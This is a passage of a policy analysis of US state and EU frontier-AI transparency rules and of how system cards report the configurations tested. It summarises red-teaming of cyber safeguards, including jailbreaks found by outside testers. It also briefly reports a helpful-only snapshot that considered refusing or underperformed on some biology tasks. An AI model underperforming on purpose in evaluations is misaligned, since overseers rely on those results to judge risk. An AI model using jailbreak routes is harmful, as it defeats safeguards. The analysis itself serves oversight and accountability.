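The Act has no equivalent of the EU Code's broad definition of a model. California's definition depends on training, so two access tiers that run the same weights are most naturally one frontier model, and one report is enough for both. Adding classifiers doesn't affect whether the model passes the threshold. It therefore seems a stretch to argue that a model with classifiers is a different model from the same one without them because the Act defines an AI model as a "machine-based system".

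If a developer trained the fast model in a pair like GPT-5's separately and used fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26, the Act would not require a report on that model, even if it answered most of the product's users.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a very capable model before earning that much only has to publish the first list, which includes no test results.

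A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Releasing it to a few vetted security firms therefore counts, and the developer cannot wait until the general public has access to publish the report. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer can send a helpful-only version to outside testers without publishing anything.

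Use by the developer's own staff doesn't trigger the duty to publish either. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The public may therefore never see results for the least restricted version of a model, even if hundreds of employees use it every day.

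### Promises in the developer's own framework

Under subdivision (a), a large developer must also publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, reviews them before deployment and uses third parties. None of the topics covers how to record or report a tested configuration.

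A developer can still choose to make promises about configurations in its framework. If it promised to test the final snapshot with the safeguards that customers will get, it would have to do so, and California could penalise it for testing an earlier snapshot instead. A promise to name the snapshot in each report would also be binding.

The weakness of this route is that the developer decides what to promise. It can also withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Because a precise commitment carries a much greater risk of penalties than a vague one, the Act may discourage the precision that would make frameworks useful to readers.

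Industry best practice might put some pressure on developers that make vague disclosures. Under subdivision (c)(4), developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed it. This clause weakens the argument for an implied duty, because it suggests that the legislature saw fuller disclosure as optional. Subdivision (a)(1) is a little stronger, because it requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices". If most leading developers began to label every result with its configuration, a developer that didn't would have to describe how it approaches such practices. But it could probably do so in general terms, and it could dispute that any consensus existed.

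### Could a true figure be misleading?

Subdivision (e) bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It bars large developers from making them about how they follow their framework as well. The ban also covers statements outside the transparency report, such as blog posts, interviews and testimony. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law.

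In an invented case, a large developer offers one model in two tiers. The consumer tier has classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the specialist tier, which serves several thousand customers at biotech companies, lacks them. Testers attack each tier 200 times and get dangerous help once from the consumer tier and 60 times from the specialist tier. The developer's transparency report states: "In our tests, the model's safeguards stopped 99.5% of attempts to obtain help with biological weapons." The report does not mention the specialist tier.

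The figure is correct for the consumer tier. The statement is arguably misleading, though, because it refers to "the model", and an ordinary reader would assume that the number holds wherever the developer offers the model. The true figure for the specialist tier is 70%, and that difference is surely material to a reader who wants to know how easily someone could misuse the model. It is hard to argue that the wording was reasonable, because the developer knew both results and could have added "on our consumer product".

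The developer could reasonably reply that every word of the sentence is true, that a summary necessarily leaves things out, and that the Act bans misleading statements but does not mention omissions. More importantly, a higher success rate for attackers doesn't always mean a higher catastrophic risk. If the developer checks the identity of each specialist and monitors their use, a tier with weaker classifiers could be safer overall than a consumer product open to anyone. The omitted number would then be a poor measure of the risk that the statute is concerned with. If it were published, attackers might also learn from it which accounts to steal.

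The reply about risk is the strongest, but the developer would have to show the facts that support it. With thousands of customers and a 30% success rate, vetting would have to be very effective to keep the risk low, so the statement is probably misleading. If the specialist tier had only ten customers, all of them government laboratories, the case for calling the statement misleading would be much weaker. The Act defines neither "material" nor "misleading", so the outcome would depend on how a court interpreted those words.

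Small changes to the wording or the facts would change the answer:

- **The developer names the tier.** If the sentence is about "our consumer product", it is accurate and a reader can see its limits. The developer still hasn't disclosed the specialist result, but silence about a second tier is much harder to attack than a broad claim that the second tier contradicts.
- **The developer gives only a conclusion.** "Catastrophic risk from this model is low" covers every tier. It would be misleading only if the specialist tier made the overall risk more than low, which is harder to prove than a gap between two percentages.
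- **The developer never tested the specialist tier.** It could then say more plausibly that it acted in good faith. But it knew that the classifiers were off in that tier, so an unqualified claim about "the model" might still be unreasonable. It is an awkward feature of the rule that a company that tests less may find it easier to defend what it publishes.

The ban therefore encourages developers to label the figures they publish, since a label is the easiest protection against a charge of misleading readers. The ban doesn't require them to publish a figure for any particular tier, including the worst.

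### System cards and redactions

Developers need not write a separate transparency report. Under subdivision (c)(3), they can instead publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. This avoids duplication but makes it hard to tell which parts of a 200-page card are there because the law requires them. If a developer's next card dropped the paragraph that named the tested snapshot, a reader could not tell from the card alone whether the developer had considered that paragraph voluntary or required.

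Subdivision (f) lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, to the extent that the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A classifier's blocking threshold would often qualify for redaction, but a snapshot's name usually would not unless it revealed something about unreleased products.

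The rule requires a developer that includes its test settings and then redacts them to explain the redaction. But the Act doesn't require developers to include the settings, and leaving them out is simpler because an omission needs no explanation, at least if "redact" has its ordinary meaning.

### Penalties, and how a violation might come to light

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a compliant report, makes a misleading statement, fails to report a safety incident as required, or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is about 0.2% of revenue. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a system card with five misleading figures would be one violation or five.

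The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. A small developer that misdescribed its tests would break the Act without risking a fine under it, although it could still be liable under other laws.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and SB 53 does not give the state routine access to the test records that could show a published account is wrong. The Attorney General is most likely to learn of an error from an employee. The Act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. An evaluator who knew that the published figure for "the model" came from one well-protected tier could make such a report. Large developers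 must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

### New York's lost duty to keep repeatable test records

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. Legislators had agreed to amend it the following January to bring it closer to California's law, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

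The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version legislators first passed, required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a model and the results, in enough detail for third parties "to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model and for five more years.

This duty would have covered most of a configuration. Nobody could repeat a hacking test without knowing which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether the classifiers were on. The record would also have needed to include the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show. It is less clear that the duty covered the model snapshot, because it required the *procedure* to be repeatable, not the result, and a developer could have argued that others can follow a procedure without having the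 same weights.

The rule applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and it did not require the developer to publish the test records or send them to anyone. The Attorney General had an express right to see the developer's safety and security protocol on request, but the text included no similar right to see the test records. Third parties who might have repeated the tests had no right to see the records either. The main benefit would have been that the records existed for any later investigation.

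Two other provisions of the first version would have helped. The safety protocol, which the developer had to publish with redactions, had to describe in detail how the developer tested for critical harm. The tests had to cover whether modifying the model, running it with more computing resources or combining it with other software could make it more dangerous. None of the three current state laws has a similar list of configuration changes. The first version also prohibited knowing and materially misleading "omissions" in or about the required documents. In the invented case above, failing to mention the specialist tier could alone have been a violation, if the Attorney General showed that the developer had acted knowingly.

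The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed all of this and replaced it with a text modelled on California's. The current wording, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, contains neither the replication rule nor the word "omissions". The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the first version as in force from March 19, 2026. Its entry for the amendment, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives March 27 as the date of adoption, which means the replication rule was in force for eight days if both dates are right. The same entry gives January 1, 2027 as the start of the new duties.

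*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". That is a fair description of the duty to publish safety policies, but not of the rules on test records, where the amendments in effect replaced detailed private records with brief public ones. The public gained a summary of test results, which the first version did not require developers to publish, but the change was a poor one for anyone who wants to know what a developer tested.

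New York's remaining differences from California are small, with one exception. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York also omitted California's clause encouraging, but not requiring, developers to follow best practice, which removes one argument against reading the reporting duty broadly. But both states require the same contents in the transparency report.

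The exception is New York's power to make rules. The state is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act and can adopt rules to implement it. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. Without waiting for the legislature, it could propose that developers state the model snapshot, safeguards and settings with every published result. A developer might challenge such a rule by arguing that a power to "consider" requirements is not a power to impose them. The clause's examples, such as information after an incident and the sharing of plans, are also not closely related to test configurations, although the list is expressly open-ended. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology will review California's Act each year, but only to recommend changes to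 the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

### Machine-readable summaries in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as sharing one "core regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports that description, since it requires the same contents in a transparency report as California's law and has nearly identical rules on misleading statements and redactions.

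Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That purpose seems to call for disclosing the configuration tested, but the Act doesn't define "machine-readable" or list the fields a file must contain, so a developer could still publish a data file with only the name of each test and its score. Because the rule is about format, a court probably wouldn't read its stated purpose as a duty to disclose more.

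The format rule could still be useful, because once developers publish their results as data, readers can easily see that one company's file has a column for reasoning effort and another's does not. A common template with columns for snapshot, safeguards and settings would take developers little extra work, since they must already know these things to run their tests. The Illinois clause that lets developers publish the required information in a system card doesn't mention the format rule, so an ordinary card with its results in charts may not be enough.

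The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but doesn't require developers to have a framework until 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no such delay, so reports in 2027 may have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should rarely matter, because California already requires large developers to have one. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance.

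| | California | New York, first version | New York, from 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Summary | None required | Summary | Machine-readable summary |
| Tested configuration | No express duty | Unpublished records that let others repeat the procedure | No express duty | No express duty |
| Misleading statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned if knowing, including omissions | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned, with a good-faith exception |
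| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

### How federal law could displace these duties

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for a government-only access tier, because a secrecy clause might prevent the developer from describing that tier's tests or safeguards.

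Skadden warned in January 2026 that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act, which Hochul had signed soon after a White House executive order aimed at curbing state laws like it. A House bill with its own testing requirement was introduced on July 23, 2026, and was under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*.

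A federal law could also reduce disclosure in Illinois without preempting state law. In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following a suitable federal standard, but must still publish its transparency reports. In Illinois, such a developer can count as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The standard must have comparable rules on incident reports and audits, and must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act. None of these conditions expressly requires the standard to include a public report of test results. The state's emergency management agency decides which federal standards qualify. Unless it reads "substantially equivalent" strictly, a developer could argue that it no longer has to produce the machine-readable summaries that Illinois requires.

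## When does a change after release require a new report?

Under the EU Code, a developer must update its Model Report when a change seriously weakens its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and large developers write their own explanations of how they apply that phrase. The EU test can cover a looser classifier or a new access tier, whereas California's is most naturally read as covering changes to the model itself. Neither rule specifies how big a change has to be.

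### The EU test

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the EU rule in Measure 7.6 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The examples include:

- a condition under which the signatory said its justification would fail has come about;
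- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or affordances (roughly, what its tools and computing power allow it to do) change materially, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing at run time;
- people start to use the model, or build it into other software, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one;
- better test methods or new evidence suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

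A report can therefore go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Gradual changes can also require an update, because the test is whether the original argument still holds, rather than how large the latest change was. If ten adjustments to a classifier each let through slightly more harmful requests, the signatory must update the report once their combined effect undermines the argument.

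When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish that report and a full risk assessment before it puts the change on the market. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. If something else triggers the update, such as an incident, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish both. Users may get a change before the AI Office receives the updated report, because the signatory has five business days after internal approval to send it. The extension for developers that send an interim report also applies to updates.

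Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points to notice when a change matters. They describe and justify these points in their safety framework, and can define them by user access or computing power at run time, among other things. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment, and possibly to the full process that precedes an updated report.

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. If OpenAI submitted its report on GPT-6 Astra at launch on September 3, 2026, the first periodic update would be due in early March 2027. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

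The first of these exceptions does not mention safeguards, so a developer that had loosened a classifier could argue that the model itself was unchanged and that no periodic update was due. The Code's appendix on sources of risk makes this harder to argue, because it lists release strategies and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". But it doesn't say which of the listed items are affordances.

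The six-month rule may also stop requiring periodic updates on an older model once the company has released several stronger ones, even if millions of people still use the older model. The AI Office can request the detailed description of safeguards that Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep up to date, but it would need a reason to ask.

### California's "substantially modified" version

In Public.Law's copy of SB 53, paragraph (a)(6) of the disclosure section requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The section does not define "substantially modified".

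The developer's decision about whether a modification is substantial may not be final. A developer could argue that the legislature left the decision to it, since the paragraph refers to how *the developer* determines the matter. But smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified versions, and they don't need a framework, so "substantially modified" must have some meaning independent of one. A framework that counted only complete retraining might therefore be too narrow. In practice, a court would have little guidance beyond the developer's framework, and a developer that followed a sensible published definition would be hard to penalise.

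The choice of definition makes a big difference. Three invented definitions would treat four common changes, none of which alters the weights, as follows:

| The model is substantially modified if... | Looser classifier threshold | New system prompt | Higher reasoning limit | New tier with fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the developer trains its weights further | No | No | No | No |
| its test scores pass a capability threshold in the framework | No | Rarely | If extra reasoning lifts a score past the threshold | No |
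| a change to the model or its safeguards could materially raise catastrophic risk | If enough additional harmful requests get through | Rarely | If the added ability is dangerous enough | If vetting doesn't make up for the missing safeguards |

The first definition is the easiest to apply and fits the Act's training-based definition of a frontier model. The third is closest to the EU test and much better suited to the Act's purpose, but it relies on the developer's own judgement of risk. If two companies used different definitions, they could make the same change and only one of them would publish anything.

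A definition also needs a baseline, because a developer that compares each version only with the one before could transform a model in small steps without ever publishing a new report. Comparing each version with the last version it reported on would prevent this, but the Act doesn't require it.

### Four changes under both rules

Suppose Anthropic later relaxes the temporarily strict safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 by changing a classifier's threshold. The EU Code treats a model with different safeguards as a new version, so this is arguably a deliberate change to the model even though the weights stay the same. Anthropic would probably have to reassess the risk and update the report before making the change if it had relied on the stricter threshold to justify the release, but not if it had argued from the start that the looser threshold was safe enough.

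Measure 7.6 doesn't include weaker safeguards among its examples, although Measure 1.3 lists them as grounds for reassessing the developer's safety framework. Measure 7.6's examples aren't exhaustive, so the omission shouldn't affect whether weaker safeguards require a new report.

In California, relaxing the threshold would probably not require a new report unless Anthropic's framework counted the change as a substantial modification. But if Anthropic kept making a claim about its safeguards that was true only under the old threshold, that claim could be misleading.

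In the EU, **a new system prompt** makes the Model Report inaccurate, because the report has to contain the prompt. That alone doesn't require an update, since the case for accepting the risk may be unaffected. For example, a new instruction about tone wouldn't require one, but removing the instruction that steers Grok 4's chat product away from partisan answers might, because harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It is unclear how much a prompt must alter the model's behaviour before the change is material, so the AI Office could have an outdated prompt for months.

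In California, a new prompt would almost never require a new report. The state's transparency report doesn't have to include the prompt, and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover political manipulation.

**A higher reasoning limit.** More computing at run time is one of the EU Code's examples, so this change is the easiest of the four to bring under Measure 7.6. If more reasoning raised a hacking score as much as it raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness, the change would surely be material. However, a developer could raise the limit later without undermining its case for release if it had tested the maximum before launch, based its case on that result, and had evidence that the safeguards hold at the higher setting. Developers therefore have a good reason to test the highest setting before launch, even if they don't plan to sell it yet.

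The same change is difficult to fit into California's Act because it involves no training. Longer reasoning could make a model much better at hacking, and the developer could plausibly say that it had not modified the model.

**A new tier with fewer safeguards.** The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) writes that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and later added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. GPT-5.5-Cyber was the most permissive of three tiers. Verified defenders in the middle tier faced fewer classifier refusals than ordinary users.

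Under the EU Code, whether the developer must reassess the risk before launch depends largely on who gets access, because limiting access to vetted users is itself a safeguard. A developer could reasonably argue that a few verified defenders barely affect the overall risk. The argument gets weaker as more customers join the tier, but the Code sets no cutoff. The developer can avoid this uncertainty by assessing the tier in its original report, which must already describe versions the developer is about to offer.

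In California, whether a more permissive tier needs a new report may depend on how the developer builds it. Switching off a classifier for some customers leaves the model unchanged, but fine-tuning a more permissive version modifies it, perhaps substantially. Only the fine-tuned tier might therefore need a new report, even though both could pose the same risk to the public.

### How OpenAI documents updates

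OpenAI's current practice goes further than California clearly requires. Its *Deployment safety* page lists several documents on models it released or updated in October 2026, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, an "October 2026 update" for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for Luna dated October 29. It also lists a separate system card for GPT-6 Cyber.

An addendum can cover many topics, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra reaches the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework and keeps the protections built for Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and alignment. This is sensible because a new model's trained refusals may not work as well as its predecessor's, even if it inherits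 the same classifiers.

OpenAI also edits existing cards, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log with six entries from September 2026. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores, clarified the limits of its alignment tests, noted that it had updated some of those tests, and added appendices on Sol, Luna and "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. The log is useful for tracking the card, but none of the entries records a change to Astra's classifiers or system prompt, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI made any such changes that month.

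OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update card from August 6, is the clearest example of separating versions. OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT while the July versions stayed in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. The new versions kept the old names, so the card labels each version by month. OpenAI also reran its tests and disclosed that the August Sol did significantly worse on a self-harm evaluation than the model it replaced, although online experiments found no increase in bad responses. Month labels work only if a model changes at most once a month. If both of Luna's October documents describe changes to the model, "the October version" could refer to two different versions.

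The August card also shows how an otherwise careful update can omit results for some settings. OpenAI gave paying users a slider for reasoning effort, but ran its safety evaluations at the lowest setting, to represent the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the maximum. The card therefore contains no disallowed-content scores for the slider's higher settings.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and it published the addendum 24 days later. The update cut undesirable responses by 65–80%, a large change in behaviour. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if a similar update counted as a substantial modification today, OpenAI would have to publish a report by the day of deployment. However, the Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover mental health,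 so a framework concerned only with that risk could leave out such an update.

Addenda can also be hard to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safeguards as "largely the same" as in the GPT-5 card, so readers have to consult the older document and guess what changed. OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so a score that differs from the launch figure may reflect a change in the model or in the test.

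### Three triggers in place of "material change"

In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms like "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission has an indicative threshold for substantial modification based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around a model. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

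- **Capability triggers** apply when a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a dangerous capability that the model lacked. The developer must then fully re-evaluate the model.
- **Drift triggers** apply when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount, even if its name stays the same. The developer must update its documentation.
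- **Component triggers** apply when the developer changes a part of the deployed system, such as a system prompt, classifier, tool, routing rule or limit on computing at run time. The developer must log the change and disclose it within a fixed period.

Component triggers would help most with the four changes above. The developer would log a new classifier threshold, system prompt or reasoning limit whether or not it considered the change important. If the change also affected refusals or capabilities enough, the developer would have to re-evaluate the model. It is less certain that the triggers would cover a new access tier, because the list of components doesn't mention tiers. A developer that tested only its consumer product would find no change, so the rule would need to treat the new tier's missing classifier as a changed component.

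The thresholds are only illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours should count and how to calibrate drift. Calibration matters because results vary between runs even when the model hasn't changed. If a model refuses each of 1,000 harmful prompts with 95% probability, its refusal rate in two runs would differ by more than one percentage point about 30% of the time, so a one-point threshold would often produce false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 5% would take about 3,650 prompts. A wider threshold would need fewer prompts but would miss more real changes.

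Abraham and Bucknall also warn that developers could tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour that the tests don't cover drifts. Rotating the tests, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. If developers log every change, a component log is the most promising of the three, because it gives them no test score to aim for.

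## What do system cards say about the configurations tested?

Anthropic and OpenAI usually state whether safeguards were on during a test, but they are less consistent about stating which snapshot they tested. They also don't give results for every form of a model that customers can use. Both companies test dangerous abilities on different configurations from those they use to test safeguards, so readers have to check which configuration each result applies to. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the most useful example because it covers one model in two forms.

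### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and at launch only vetted partners that defend critical software could use it. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

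When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In the API, the request fails by default and the developer receives a reason, but developers can turn on a fallback to another model.

Anthropic's default rule is that results come from the final snapshot of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and it undertakes to note which of the two it tested. There are several exceptions, and the card contains results from at least five configurations:

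| Configuration | Main tests | Who gets this configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Expert tests and trials on biological and chemical weapons; automated tests on known biological weapons | Testers only |
| Final Mythos 5, safeguards off | Hacking ability; automated tests on novel biological weapons; harmful requests | Vetted partners |
| Fable 5 through the API, no system prompt | Harmful and harmless requests | Developers |
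| Fable 5 on claude.ai, near-final system prompt | Harmful and harmless requests | Consumers |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Most outside attacks on the cyber safeguards | Testers only |

On June 11, two days after release, Anthropic recorded that its safeguard against frontier AI development now switched users to an Opus model, and it updated the card to match. Copies of the card saved on launch day describe the earlier version of the safeguard.

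In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. In the system card, when Anthropic considers the risk that Fable 5 might undermine the work of other organisations, it treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. The second approach is more accurate because the weights alone don't determine which model answers.

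### Biological tests on an earlier snapshot

Anthropic used the earlier helpful-only snapshot for red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and for uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people plan an attack. It also used that snapshot for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel weapons, because refusals had not lowered scores on those tests.

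Using a helpful-only version is sensible, but using an earlier snapshot adds some uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it did not directly compare the earlier snapshot with the final version, although it expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. They probably are, but a small difference could matter when a score is close to a threshold.

On two long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.77 and 0.91. The results section attributes both scores to "Claude Mythos 5", but they came from the earlier helpful-only version, which is disclosed only several pages before. The final snapshot might have scored above 0.80 on both. The difference mattered little in this case because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and had applied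 the corresponding protections.

Anthropic also saw the helpful-only version consider refusing, or underperform, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but concluded that this did not significantly affect its findings.

Anthropic describes the settings of some automated tests in detail. In one, the model had to design RNA sequences for an unknown function. It had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Anthropic ran eight attempts per model. In a variant, each model had 24 hours, two million tokens and access to eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5 generally did better in the variant, so a reader who saw only the variant's scores would overestimate how well the model does without help.

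The hardware a test runs on can also be part of the configuration. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, and it found that earlier runs had used virtual machines with different processors, which affected the measured speedups. When it repeated the test on a fixed type of processor, the older Mythos Preview's score rose from 42.42× to 60.81×. Mythos 5 scored 69.61×, which is 64% above Mythos Preview's original score but only 14% above the corrected one. A disclosure rule that listed the required settings could easily have left out the processor.

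### Hacking ability and the safeguards against it

Anthropic ran all the hacking tests in its main capability section on Mythos 5 through the API with safeguards off, the same configuration that vetted cybersecurity partners get. On the Firefox test that Anthropic later used for Opus 5, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic doesn't report scores for Fable 5 on these tests. It argues that Fable's classifiers consistently detect the tests and route them to Opus 4.8, so Fable performs almost identically to that model. Part of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

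However, they took 27 turns on average to do so. If Fable 5 worked at Mythos 5's level until then, Opus 4.8 would start with an advantage it lacks when tested alone. In the API, where a blocked request fails by default, Fable 5 might instead do worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but a direct score for each product would be better evidence.

The ExploitBench results also show that a table can omit a setting described in the text. In the plain version of the test, the model made one uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns. In the other version, the software prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.44 of the 16 milestones in the plain version and 10.75 with the reminders. Anthropic's results table lists 10.75 with no note about the reminders or about which version produced the other models' figures. The difference is small here,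 but the reminders might matter much more on another test.

Anthropic relied heavily on another model, Opus 4.8, to test the safeguards for Fable 5, the model it was releasing. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. About 98% of the attempts in the two competitions were therefore on Opus 4.8.

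Anthropic explains why the stand-in was imperfect. One part of the safeguard reads the model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train a separate version for Opus 4.8. Participants also had no API access, which prevented highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block.

The tests closer to the real product gave a more mixed picture:

- **Anthropic's automated attacker**, similar to the one it later used against Opus 5, completed 5% of its short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards.
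- **The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)**, a government body, tested the final launch version of Fable's cyber safeguards. It found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days it could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get long tasks completed.
- **Trajectory Labs** tested Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards and found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw. It had developed the attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

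Trajectory Labs' experience suggests that a result from one version of a classifier may not hold for the next, even when the version names and general design stay the same. But these results don't show that Fable 5 was easier to break than the stand-in, because the attackers had different skills, time and tools.

### The API and the consumer site

Anthropic reports many of its harmful-request results separately for the API and claude.ai. It tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active, and calls the results a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June. The later harmful-request tests of Opus 5 left out the production classifiers, so they were less like what users get than the Fable 5 tests.

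| Test of Fable 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Long conversations about child safety handled appropriately | 88% | 96% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 58% | 96% |

The gap on suicide and self-harm is far larger than the margins of error, which are 14 points for the API and 6 for claude.ai. Before the release, Anthropic's experts found that the model too often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin, so Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt to discourage this. Anthropic encourages developers who use the API to add similar safeguards. An app without them would probably score closer to the API's 58%, so the claude.ai figure would be seriously misleading about that app.

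Scores for different models are also not always directly comparable. Anthropic reports Fable and Mythos only with extended reasoning on, because they have no other mode, but it averages the Opus and Sonnet scores over runs with and without it. Opus 4.8's API score for harmful requests, 97.46%, is slightly higher than Fable's, but only the Opus score includes runs without extended reasoning. Anthropic explains this difference in the text above the tables, so someone who copies only a table will miss it.

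### Would the highest score over several snapshots be better?

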